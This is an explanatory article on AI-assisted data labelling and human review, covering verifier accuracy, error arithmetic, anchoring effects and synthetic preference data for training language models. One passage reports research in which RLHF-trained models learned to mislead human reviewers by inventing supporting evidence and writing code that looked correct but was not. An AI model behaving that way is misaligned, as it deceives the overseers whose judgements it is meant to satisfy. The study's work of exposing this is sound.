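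To test the verifiers, the team used items that several people had reviewed. They set one person's answer aside and treated the majority of the others as correct. On mask quality, the person matched the majority 75% of the time and the model 77.7%. On completeness, the figures were 81.8% for the person and 81.1% for the model.

The human benchmark is low, because trained reviewers disagreed with their colleagues on roughly a fifth to a quarter of the items. The test also defines accuracy as agreement with most reviewers, so a model that has learned from many people's decisions can beat a single person simply by lacking that person's quirks. The result means the verifier is a good stand-in for a typical reviewer. If most reviewers make the same mistake, the verifier will probably make it too, and the test would count it as correct.

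The verifiers were less dependable on new types of pictures or phrases. The mask-quality verifier was usually as accurate as people from the start, but the completeness verifier was usually worse and needed a few thousand human decisions on the new material to match them.

Carion and colleagues also ran the engine without people. SAM 3 drew the masks, the verifiers checked them, and nobody corrected the failures. This produced a synthetic dataset of 1.4 billion masks on 39 million pictures, compared with 52 million masks on 5.2 million pictures in the main dataset.

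### What the labels were worth in training

To compare the datasets, the team trained models on different combinations and scored them on a benchmark that people had annotated. The score multiplies two quantities:

score = 100 × F1 × MCC

F1 measures the quality of the masks in pictures that contain the object. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct masks, FP the number of spurious ones and FN the number of missed objects. A model that finds eight of ten buses and also outlines two vans gets 16 / 20, or 0.8. A mask counts as correct if its IoU with the human mask reaches a set threshold, and the team averages F1 over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures only how well the model judges whether the object is present. It is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers no better than chance, so a model with perfect masks would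 still score zero if it guessed about presence.

A model trained only on existing outside datasets scored 23.7. Adding synthetic labels raised the score to 32.8, and adding the main dataset instead raised it to 45.5. Training on all three gave a score of 47.4. Model verifiers had approved a large part of the main dataset, although it is often described as human-checked. People corrected the labels that failed verification in the main dataset, but not in the synthetic set.

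Synthetic labels were therefore useful, but far less so per picture than labels from the main dataset. These experiments used a smaller version of the model and 45% of the synthetic set, about 18 million pictures. A random 1% of the main dataset, about 50,000 pictures, gave a score of 34.0, slightly higher than the synthetic labels for all 18 million pictures.

Part of the gap comes from differences in the images and phrases rather than from who checked the labels. The benchmark and the main dataset both cover crowded scenes and specialised vocabulary, while the synthetic set has only web pictures with phrases from captions. On the benchmark's web pictures with caption phrases, the synthetic labels scored 34.5 and the full main dataset 40.3. On narrow food and drink terms, the synthetic labels scored 30.1 and the full main dataset 53.3.

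The food and drink experiment separates the two explanations by comparing the kinds of label on the same subject. The team removed food and drink from the training data of both SAM 3 and the verifiers, then gathered web pictures of it. Since SAM 3 didn't know the narrow terms, they prompted it with broader categories that it handled well. They made three versions of the resulting labels. The first was the raw proposals. For the second, the model verifiers removed bad masks and checked for completeness. For the third, people did both checks and filled in whatever was missing.

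The team trained the same base model on increasing amounts of each version, mixed in equal parts with general data from the main dataset. Training on the raw proposals, which is close to ordinary self-training, helped a little. Training on the labels from the model verifiers, which required no human time, helped much more. The results were slightly worse than with human-checked labels at first, but caught up as the amount of data grew.

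This is the strongest result in favour of labels made without people, but it depends on including general data in the training set. When the team trained on the food and drink labels alone, all three versions did worse and the gap between the human and the synthetic labels widened. Carion and colleagues attribute this mainly to objects that the synthetic labels had missed. A verifier can detect that a plum in a bowl of fruit is unmarked, but it can't draw the missing mask. People had added such missing masks in the general data, which apparently made up for their absence in the synthetic labels.

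Synthetic labels can improve SAM 3 because the system that makes them is better than SAM 3 alone. On the benchmark, a version of SAM 3 scored 54.0. The score rose to 61.2 when the completeness verifier also judged whether the object was present, and to 62.3 when the other verifier removed bad masks. People scored 72.8, so the verifiers closed a little under half of the gap. They had learned, mostly from human decisions, to recognise errors that SAM 3 still made.

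### Where human judgement remains

The verifiers were trained on people's decisions, and people still correct the failures. The last stage of SAM 3's training on pictures drops the synthetic set and keeps only the best-checked data. People also labelled the benchmark. In its most carefully annotated part, three people labelled each image-phrase pair without seeing SAM 3's proposals, although they used the original SAM to help them draw. Phrases chosen to mislead the model have only one human label each, because three would have cost too much.

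Three annotators labeled each item, and they sometimes disagreed even about visible things, such as the number of houses or pieces of broccoli or, in one case, whether a vehicle was a Jeep. When Carion and colleagues scored one randomly chosen annotator against another, the result was 55.5. When they used the two closest answers for each item, it was 76.2. The human score of 72.8 on the whole benchmark uses the second, more generous method. SAM 3 is scored similarly, against whichever of the three human answers its masks fit best. Comparing the model's 54.0 with the 55.5 would therefore make it look closer to human performance than it is.

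The best-fit rule suits phrases with several reasonable interpretations, and SAM 3 also has a component for them. Without this component, a model trained on two interpretations of "large circular shape" tends to output both, each with about 50% confidence. The component learns the interpretations separately and picks the more likely one.

The project avoided other disagreements by leaving out some phrases. Annotators could reject phrases such as "it" or "blue", and a model later learned to filter them. Carion and colleagues say that this made the annotations more consistent. Discarding pictures without one obvious salient object had the same effect for Liu's team. Carion and colleagues also tried to stop SAM 3 from responding to subjective descriptions of people, such as "a smart person" or "a dull person", by training it to draw no mask for them. The policy is sensible, but the label "no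 match" then records the team's decision about what the model should do, so nobody could check it against the photograph.

People and a verifier seem to agree less when the phrases are more abstract. *Conversational Image Segmentation* (2026) used a model to check masks for requests such as "Segment the objects currently providing thermal insulation". The model and human annotators agreed on whether to accept a mask in about 70% of cases, even though the annotators could see the model's suggested decision, which may have swayed them. In one case, the model accepted a mask that covered both a blanket and the person under it, and the human rejected it. In another, the request was for "the object reflected by the window glass". The model counted the reflection as correct, while the human accepted the object itself. The project kept many of the disputed items as training data but relied on human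 checks for its benchmark.

Both sides could agree on the blanket case, because anyone can see that the mask includes the person. The window case depends on what the words mean, so a clearer request would settle it. When people disagree about whether a comment is toxic, neither looking again nor clearer wording may settle it. A verifier trained on people's accept and reject decisions would learn the most common view, and the usual test, which compares its decisions with the majority's, would score it higher for overruling the minority.

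## Does a person's check make a model's label true?

SAM 3's verifiers learned from people's decisions to accept or reject a model's masks. Many other datasets use such decisions directly. A language model labels the items, people look at some or all of the labels, and the project calls the result "human-verified" or "human-validated". How much the check adds depends on which labels people looked at and how well they notice errors when they see the model's answer first.

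### Which labels does a person see?

In full review, a person looks at every label. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of 257 papers, used this method. Language models tagged each paper with the concerns it raised, and the researchers checked every tag against the paper's text and the tag's written definition. They also searched each paper for concerns the models had missed, since reading the proposed tags alone could not reveal them.

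In selective review, people see only the doubtful labels. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), which deals with the written plans for clinical trials, has a language model judge the proposed labels and sends its low-confidence judgments to experts. The experts also get a random sample of items, since a model can be confident and wrong. *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026) selects by category instead. It compared a model's scores with human scores for each aspect of programmers' prompts. The model then scored the aspects on which it agreed well enough with people, and people kept scoring the others.

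In a spot check, people look at a random sample of the labels, and the rest enter the dataset unchecked. For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), language models labelled about 98,000 social media posts for harmful content about US elections. Mechanical Turk workers then labelled 1,000 of the posts, with five labels for each. They worked from the raw posts with the same instructions as the models, so the models' answers could not sway them. A check like this measures the quality of the labels but leaves nearly all of them unchanged.

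### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a model gets a share e of its labels wrong. Reviewers catch and fix a share c of the wrong labels, and spoil a share s of the right ones by changing them. After full review,

errors left = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

If a model mislabels 8% of items, and reviewers correct 60% of those errors but change 2% of the correct labels to wrong ones, then 5.0% of the dataset is wrong after review. That consists of 3.2% that the reviewers missed and 1.8% that they introduced, so more than a third of the remaining errors come from the reviewers.

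With a better model, the same reviewers make the labels less accurate. If the model errs on only 1% of items, they miss errors in 0.4% of items and add errors to nearly 2%, so the error rate rises to 2.4%. The break-even model error rate is e = s / (c + s), or about 3.2% here. A project that upgrades its model can drop below this rate without noticing, because the reviewers are working exactly as before.

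If new reviewers with the same habits check the first reviewers' output in a second round, the error rate falls from 5.0% to 3.9%. Further rounds bring it closer to 3.2% but never below that.

Selective review can do about as well as full review for much less work, provided the model's confidence is low where it is wrong. Suppose 80 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a reviewer sees only the 200 that the model is least sure of. If those 200 contain 50 of the errors, the reviewer fixes 30 and spoils 3 correct labels, which leaves 53 errors. Full review would leave 50. If the 200 contained all 80 errors, only 34 would remain, fewer than after full review, because the reviewer would have had fewer correct labels to spoil.

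Suppose people spot-check 300 random labels and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 1%. The project can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%, which still allows about 10,000 errors in a million labels. This bound holds only if the reviewers catch every error. If they catch 60% of errors, it rises to about 1.7%.

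The bound also applies only to the average error rate across the whole dataset. A class that makes up 2% of the data will contribute about six items to the sample, and six clean items rule out only error rates above 39% for that class. The number of items people check matters far more than their share of the dataset. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* cites simulations in which labelling about 1% of a dataset by hand was enough, provided annotators agreed well. One percent is a useful sample of a dataset of 98,000 posts, but it would be only 50 posts in a dataset of 5,000.

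### Suggestions that change the answer

The formula assumes that c and s are fixed and that every item has a right answer. Neither assumption is safe when the person sees the model's label first. Psychologists call the influence of a first answer on later judgement "anchoring", and relying too much on a machine's advice "automation bias".

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara's *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured how much a model's suggested labels influence human labellers, in an experiment with 410 crowd workers and over 7,000 annotations. The main dataset was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Workers marked which of 20 themes each quote mentioned, such as "employers" or "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

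A control group worked without help. The other groups saw themes that GPT-4 had picked, shown in one of three ways: as a line of text under the quote, as the same line with a note that the themes came from AI, or as highlighted answers in the form. For each quote, Schroeder and colleagues calculated the share of GPT-4's themes that the human group had also chosen, then averaged the shares.

| Annotators who had to agree | Share of GPT-4's themes chosen without suggestions | Share chosen with suggestions |
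|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

They then graded GPT-4 against the human labels, as if those were ground truth. The grade was F1, which was also part of SAM 3's score. Here F1 is 1 if GPT-4 and the people gave a theme to exactly the same quotes, and 0 if they had no quote in common. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 across the themes against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions as plain text, although its own labels were the same in both comparisons. When Meta's Llama 3.1 supplied the suggestions, its score rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79.

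It is less clear that the assisted labels were worse. The unassisted workers' agreement with one another was only poor to moderate, and someone with 20 themes to consider can easily overlook one. The two models' labels matched each other better (0.62) than either set matched the control group's. The models may both apply the themes in a way that people don't, or both may have correctly identified themes that the control group missed. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels to test which explanation was right.

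Either way, labels that a model has influenced are a poor test of that model. They can also change what a researcher concludes about the speakers. In the control group's labels, "basing decisions on data" was the least common personal motive for decisions about vaccination, with 4 quotes. In the labels made with GPT-4's suggestions in plain text, it had 19 quotes and was tied for second most common.

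The suggestions didn't save time either. Workers in the control group took 54 seconds per quote, and those who saw GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79. The assisted groups had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for the difference. Assisted workers felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed the built-in comprehension questions about as often as the control group.

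The experiment used crowd workers and themes that leave a lot to interpretation. Schroeder and colleagues say specialists, or people with ties to the community, might resist the suggestions more often.

### What makes a reviewer miss an error

When a task has definite answers, researchers can count the errors that checkers miss. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowd workers check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure for a certain year and type of emission "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves, without an AI, and copied the kinds of error that language models make on such tables.

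The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. A worker who accepted every figure would have scored 43%, and one who rejected every figure would have scored 57%. The workers scored 66% to 68%, so checking helped a little.

| What differed between workers | Result on the last seven tables |
|---|---|
| Had to enter the right figure after rejecting one | Fewer rejections; 68% accuracy, against 66% without this duty |
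| First three suggestions all correct or all wrong | No clear effect |
| Chance of a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth | No clear effect |
| Favourable attitude to AI and automation | More missed errors and lower accuracy |

Workers who had to type in a replacement let more errors through, as one would expect if they wanted to avoid extra effort. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, which outweighed the missed errors and made them more accurate overall. The difference in accuracy was no longer clear in a statistical model that took account of the workers' characteristics. Beck and colleagues stress the missed errors and suggest having one group judge the labels and another correct them, roughly as the SAM 3 project did. In most real datasets, however, the model is usually right, so wrongly rejecting good labels would reduce accuracy more than it did in this experiment. If people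 behaved the same way, requiring them to enter corrections would look better there.

The attitude result comes from 1,230 of the workers, who had filled in a survey a week earlier. The more sceptical half rejected more figures, including some correct ones, and were more accurate overall. Attitudes can't be assigned at random, so something else about sceptical people may explain this. The pattern did hold after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Workers who had not taken the survey performed like the more trusting half, so a project that recruits from the same platform should probably expect similar performance from its reviewers.

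The share of errors that workers caught varied most by type of error. They caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit or similar slip, and about 77% of those that belonged to another year or another type of emission. They caught 31% of errors that required applying one of the written rules about what counts. One correct figure depended on the distinction between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers got that table right.

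A single catch rate can therefore mislead. If reviewers catch 31% of errors and still spoil 2% of good labels, the break-even point rises from 3.2% to about 6%. Most of the remaining errors will also be conceptual, so they will follow a pattern that the next model can learn.

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment compares ways of organising a review but can't show whether people would have read the tables better on their own.

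### Where suggestions have helped

Annotators on the Penn Treebank were faster and more accurate when they corrected a program's tags than when they tagged by hand. In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) used the same corpus to test eight versions of a tagger, which tagged between 66.5% and 96.4% of words correctly. With the best version, their two annotators each needed about 2.5 minutes for ten sentences, compared with 7.5 and 11.5 minutes by hand. A version trained on only 50 sentences, which was 81.6% accurate, saved about as much time as the best. Their explanation is that reading the proposed tags takes the same time however accurate they are, and fixing the wrong ones adds little time until there are a great many.

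The effect on accuracy depended on the annotator:

| Tagger's accuracy | Stronger annotator: by hand | Stronger annotator: correcting | Weaker annotator: by hand | Weaker annotator: correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96.4% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| 81.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% | 94.6% | 95.2% |

Both taggers made the weaker annotator more accurate, but neither helped the stronger one. With the poor tagger, the stronger annotator scored 2.3 points lower and missed errors so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to a lapse of concentration. Each row covers 25 sentences, so the drop amounts to about a dozen words. Both annotators had also tagged the same sentences by hand earlier, which may have helped them the second time.

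The best tagger's suggestions also changed the kind of mistakes the stronger annotator made. The total was almost the same, but the mistakes, which were scattered without suggestions, now included a recurring error of the tagger's, labeling past participles as adjectives. Errors that follow a pattern do more damage in training than scattered ones.

Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) ran a better-controlled test in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*. Four annotators marked the grammatical structure of Czech sentences by linking each word to the word it depends on and naming the relation. Each annotator worked on some texts from scratch and corrected a parser's output on others, never seeing the same text twice. Working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long as correcting the parser. Without any other aids, annotators got 94.5% of the links and relations right from scratch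 and 95.0% when correcting, a difference within the margin of error. Agreement between annotators was slightly higher when they corrected the parser.

As with the Penn Treebank, the rise in agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because the annotators started from the same draft. The accuracy figures are more convincing because the team built its reference version by comparing all four annotations of each text, two made from scratch and two corrected. The people who wrote the guidelines then settled every difference. If both correctors had left in a parser error, it would still have been found unless both annotators who worked from scratch had made the same mistake.

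Other work on grammar has similar findings. *GiesKaNe* (2025), an account of one such project, cites a 2014 study in which suggestions that were at least 70% accurate made annotators 25–35% faster and 5–7% more accurate. It also cites a 2016 study by Eckhoff and Berdicevskis, in which suggestions for Old East Slavic texts sped up inexperienced annotators more than experienced ones and left accuracy unchanged. *Pre-annotation Matters*, a study of an Alsatian dialect by Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff, reports good quality even from tools with little or no training on the dialect. It also notes that annotators took more or less care in correcting suggestions depending on how good they thought the suggestions were.

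In the Czech experiment, trained people followed a settled manual and could have done the task unaided. Schroeder's workers were new to a set of themes that people interpret differently. Beck's workers had a right answer to find, but they mostly missed errors that required rules they had only just read. So even when a task has a definite answer, the reviewer has to know the rules well enough to reach it without help. Fort and Sagot cite a study of Hindi and Bangla by Dandapat and colleagues in which suggestions influenced untrained annotators more than trained ones. That study had no reference version, so it could not show whose labels were better.

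The results of Fort and Sagot's stronger annotator also suggest that a person who is already more accurate than the software has little to gain from it except time, and can lose accuracy by paying less attention. The annotators said that they concentrated more without suggestions.

### Answers that look right

A trained reader can check a part-of-speech tag at a glance, but a language model's answer may be a page of argument or a program. The model may also have been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes it towards answers that score highly with a reward model that predicts human raters' judgements. This favours good answers, but also bad answers that raters mistake for good ones.

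Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. In one task, a small language model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Reviewers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program. Students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

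After the training, reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, depending on the set-up, though the answers were hardly more often correct. On the reading task, with a reward model built from earlier judgements of such arguments, reviewers' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, reviewers accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after.

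The formula's catch rate fell from 59% to about 35% on those questions, though the reviewers were no less skilled. If a model mislabels 8% of items and reviewers wrongly change 2% of its correct labels, that drop would raise the share of labels that are wrong after review from 5.1% to 7.0%.

According to Wen and colleagues, the models did this on the reading task by picking out or inventing supporting evidence. On the programming task, their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, and some that were partly wrong still passed every test the reviewers wrote. The researchers had trained the models for this task by rewarding them for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the reviewers worked under tight time limits. The experiment shows that ordinary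 training can create a gap between approval and correctness, but not how large that gap would be if reviewers had a whole afternoon.

More time may not be enough for checking code, however. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written and to record them. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code, typically spending about fifty minutes on each example. CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to write critiques of code, found considerably more of the hidden bugs than these reviewers did. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called "flawless".

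CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and a reviewer who believes such a report may spoil a correct answer. A critic like this raises both c and s in the formula. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, since reviewers are generally better at judging what they are shown than at noticing omissions.

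More recent projects also use models to check people's labels. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) collects sentences that reveal something about the speaker. Its annotators had overlooked the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian, and a language model caught it. *Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of car adverts, had a model redo 5,440 human annotations and compared its labels with those of each of 44 annotators. The researchers had decided in advance to flag only annotators who agreed poorly with both the model and their colleagues. The rule flagged nobody, because too few colleagues had labelled the same items, so the researchers removed two annotators on the model's evidence alone and replaced their labels with the model's.

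A manual check confirmed that the two annotators had misunderstood the task. One had linked the word "alarm" to a power socket and a steering wheel. Only 30 records changed, so dropping the two did little harm. Agreement between people and the model then rose from a kappa of 0.687 to 0.693, but dropping people for disagreeing with the model almost guarantees such a rise. On a larger scale, the same procedure could remove annotators who were right.

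### What "human-verified" certifies

If a project reviewed every label, "human-verified" means that a person had the chance to object to each one. That person might have chosen a different label without seeing the model's, and may have missed an unknown number of errors. If the project used selective review or a spot check, a particular "human-verified" label may not have been seen by anyone.

The term means more if people give their answers before they see the model's. The annotators for *WhoSaidIt* worked in this order, and an expert later ruled on disagreements. Because the first answers are on record, anyone can see how often people changed them after seeing the model's, and in which direction. The method saves no annotation time, so it suits test sets and samples better than millions of training labels. It also misses errors that the person and the model share, unless the expert reviews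 some cases where they agreed.

Another way is to hide known errors among the labels, as McAleese and colleagues did with bugs. Suppose a project mixes in 100 labels it has deliberately made wrong and 500 it knows to be right, and reviewers reject 60 of the former and 10 of the latter. That gives c = 60% and s = 2%. If the reviewers reject 6.6% of the ordinary labels, the model's true error rate follows:

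e = (share rejected − s) / (c − s) = (0.066 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) ≈ 8%

About 5% of the labels would still be wrong after the review. Without the planted labels, the project might assume that the model's error rate was 6.6% and that the reviewers had fixed every error.

The planted errors need to resemble the real ones. Beck's workers would have seemed reliable in a test that planted only wrong digits, but careless in one that planted only misapplied rules. The bugs McAleese's contractors inserted were, on average, harder to find and more serious than the ones people had already caught in code that ChatGPT wrote.

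Nobody can plant a known error in labels for themes like those in the New York conversations, because there is no agreed answer. A project can still have people label a random sample without suggestions and publish those labels next to the reviewed ones. Users could then see how much the suggestions had changed the answers and correct their own estimates statistically.

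## How did models come to write the answers and preferences that train language models?

A base model, which has only learned to continue text, becomes an assistant by imitating written answers and learning from preference labels. In 2022, OpenAI paid people to produce both. In late 2025, the developers of Olmo 3, a strong open model, used answers written by other models and labelled 200,000 pairs of answers without any person or model comparing the two.

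### When people wrote and ranked the answers

OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by further training its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages, with about 40 contractors doing the human work.

| Stage | Prompts | What people did | What a model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | about 13,000 | Wrote an answer to each | Nothing |
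| Reward model | about 33,000 | Ranked four to nine answers to each | Wrote the answers |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | Nothing | Wrote about 256,000 answers and scored them |

Contractors also wrote most of the prompts for the first stage, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions at the time.

A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The 33,000 rankings therefore gave somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties, which the team dropped. The gap between two of the reward model's scores translates into a probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other:

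P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5, the gap is 1 and the probability that the contractor prefers A is 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training uses the same loss as the spam filter, with this probability in place of p. If the contractor preferred A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the contractor preferred B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training narrows the gap. Adding ten to every score would not change these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. The team set it at the average score of the contractors' own written answers.

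The contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, who supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed on 77.3%. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high for such a complex task. Corrected for chance, however, 72.6% agreement is a kappa of only about 0.45 (ignoring ties). In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other contractors 69.6% of the time. By this measure, a reward model predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor did.

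The last stage of training made InstructGPT more likely to give answers that the reward model scored highly. To keep InstructGPT from learning to give odd answers that the reward model overrated, the team subtracted a penalty from the score. The penalty grew as the answers became less like those InstructGPT would have given after the first stage.

Even in InstructGPT's pipeline, a model did most of the labelling. People wrote about 13,000 answers for InstructGPT to imitate. In the last stage of training, the reward model scored about 256,000 answers that InstructGPT wrote, and no person judged them. The "human feedback" in the method's name, reinforcement learning from human feedback, was the contractors' rankings, which set the reward model's standard and influenced InstructGPT only through its scores.

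The training worked well by the contractors' standards. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred an InstructGPT less than a hundredth of that size to the same GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues say they matched the model to the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers". OpenAI had selected the contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers' rankings, so the two groups' preferences were not independent. The contractors also had to guess what the customers who had sent the prompts wanted.

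### Models take over one job at a time

OpenAI had needed contractors to write its first instructions. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to write instructions instead. It started with a pool of 175 tasks written by people. In each round, a program showed GPT-3 eight tasks from the pool and prompted it for new ones, then for inputs and answers to go with them. The program discarded instructions that were too similar to existing ones and added the rest to the pool, which grew to about 52,000 instructions.

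In a check of 200 examples, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct. Training on this data still raised GPT-3's score on a benchmark of new tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT. A likely reason is that GPT-3 could already do many of the tasks but did not follow instructions, and it could learn to follow them even from wrong answers, as long as they were the kind of answer the instruction asked for.

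*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, replaced people's judgements about harm with a model's. The model answered a provocative request, criticised its answer using a written principle, and rewrote it. The rewritten answers became labels for it to imitate. For the preference labels, a model used one of 16 principles, drawn at random, to choose between two answers to a request. Its probabilities for the two answers served as the label, so a close call could be recorded as 0.6 instead of 1.

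People still wrote the principles and judged helpfulness. The preference data combined about 183,000 harmlessness comparisons by a model with about 135,000 comparisons by people. The model that criticised and rewrote the answers had also learned to be helpful from human preferences.

In 2023, Harrison Lee, Samrat Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and model preferences as training labels in *RLAIF* (short for "reinforcement learning from AI feedback"). They trained models in the same way on both kinds of label, using Google's PaLM 2 as the model judge. PaLM 2 judged each pair of answers in both orders, because such judges can favour whichever answer comes first. Human raters then compared the trained models' answers.

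| Task | Trained on human preferences | Trained on model preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless answers | 76% | 88% |

When raters compared summaries from the two trained models directly, they preferred each about half the time. PaLM 2's labels matched the human ones on about 78% of summary pairs. By comparison, Ouyang and colleagues report that researchers in earlier work on summaries agreed with each other 73% of the time.

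The experiment shows that, on these tasks, people liked the results about equally whichever labels the model had learned from. The two kinds of label may still contain different mistakes. Summaries are also short enough for a rater to judge with some confidence.

### What 20,000 human labels did for Nemotron-4

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a model whose alignment data, the examples used to turn the base model into an assistant, was over 98% synthetic. NVIDIA used about 20,000 human-annotated items. It used half as examples for the supervised stage and the other half, a dataset called HelpSteer2, to train the reward model and for preference training.

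OpenAI's reward model learned from rankings, while NVIDIA's learned to predict five ratings: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A weighted sum turned these into one score. NVIDIA found that predicting separate ratings distinguished helpfulness from irrelevant features better than ranking did. For example, a model trained on rankings can learn to give higher scores to long answers just because they are long.

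Other models supplied nearly everything else. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, wrote questions on thousands of topics. In the invented conversations, one model wrote both the user's and the assistant's lines, following instructions that gave the user a personality. NVIDIA removed polite phrases such as "Thank you for..." from the user's lines to make them more realistic.

The reward model then filtered out conversations that scored below a threshold. It also picked the better of two answers when no answer key or checking program was available. Later rounds of preference training also used the size of the gap between the two scores, so that Nemotron would not learn to avoid an answer that was only slightly worse. The preference datasets had 160,000 and 300,000 examples, and most of their labels came from a reward model trained on only 10,000 items. If the people who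 rated those items shared a bias, such as a preference for confident answers, the reward model could have passed it on to hundreds of thousands of labels.

NVIDIA first used a general language model to compare the answers, and kept a pair only if the model made the same choice with the order reversed. The company switched to the reward model because it did better on a benchmark of pairs that are hard to tell apart. The reward model chose correctly 87% of the time and the general model 54%, barely better than guessing. Other general models scored up to 81%, the result for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but none matched the reward model, so 10,000 good human labels were still worth collecting at the time.

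NVIDIA trained the first Nemotron assistant on data that Mixtral had generated, and the assistant became better than Mixtral. It then generated the data for the next version. NVIDIA concludes that a teacher model does not limit how good its student can become, although part of the improvement came from the student's stronger base model.

The figure of 20,000 probably counts only the labels collected for the project. It does not seem to include the human work in the existing datasets NVIDIA also used, which included human-annotated questions about documents and maths problems with answer keys.

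### Who labelled the data for Olmo 3?

Olmo 3 is the best recent example to study because the Allen Institute for AI published its training data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions of the model. The table shows Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Stage | Amount | Who wrote the answers | Who or what judged them |
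|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised answers | about 2.3 million examples | Mostly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 | Tests for code, programs for precise instructions, general filters |
| Preference pairs | 200,000 | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | A fixed rule: the 32B answer wins |
| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts | Olmo 3 itself | Answer checkers, tests and other programs; Qwen3 32B for chat |

QwQ and Qwen3 are open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and R1 comes from its competitor DeepSeek. The number in a Qwen3 model's name is its size in billions of parameters, so the larger is about 50 times the size of the smaller.

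In the first stage, QwQ-32B often answered the same question up to 16 times. For one set of programming problems, GPT-4.1 wrote tests and the team discarded the answers that failed them. Most conversational answers had no such test. Filters removed incomplete or repetitive answers and any that mentioned other developers. The team also removed reasoning that contained many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. People decided which traits of the teacher models Olmo should not copy, but they did not review the two million answers one by one.

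In the third stage, roughly a fifth of the prompts were general chat. Qwen3 32B scored Olmo's answers to these between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing them with a reference answer. Programs scored the answers to the other prompts.

This data still includes human work. Many of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. About 7,000 of the chat prompts in the last stage are exam questions with answers by subject experts. Before choosing between candidate models, the team also tried them on its own questions, in what it calls "vibe tests". None of this work involved writing the answers that the model imitates or choosing between two such answers.

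For the preference stage, Olmo 3's predecessor had used a more familiar method, in which many models answer a prompt and a judge model ranks the answers. Olmo 3 Think needed answers with visible reasoning, and too few open models provided these to make a varied pool. So the team had a large Qwen3 model and a tiny one answer every prompt, and marked the large model's answer "chosen" and the tiny one's "rejected". For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version without visible reasoning, the team added pairs judged by a GPT model.

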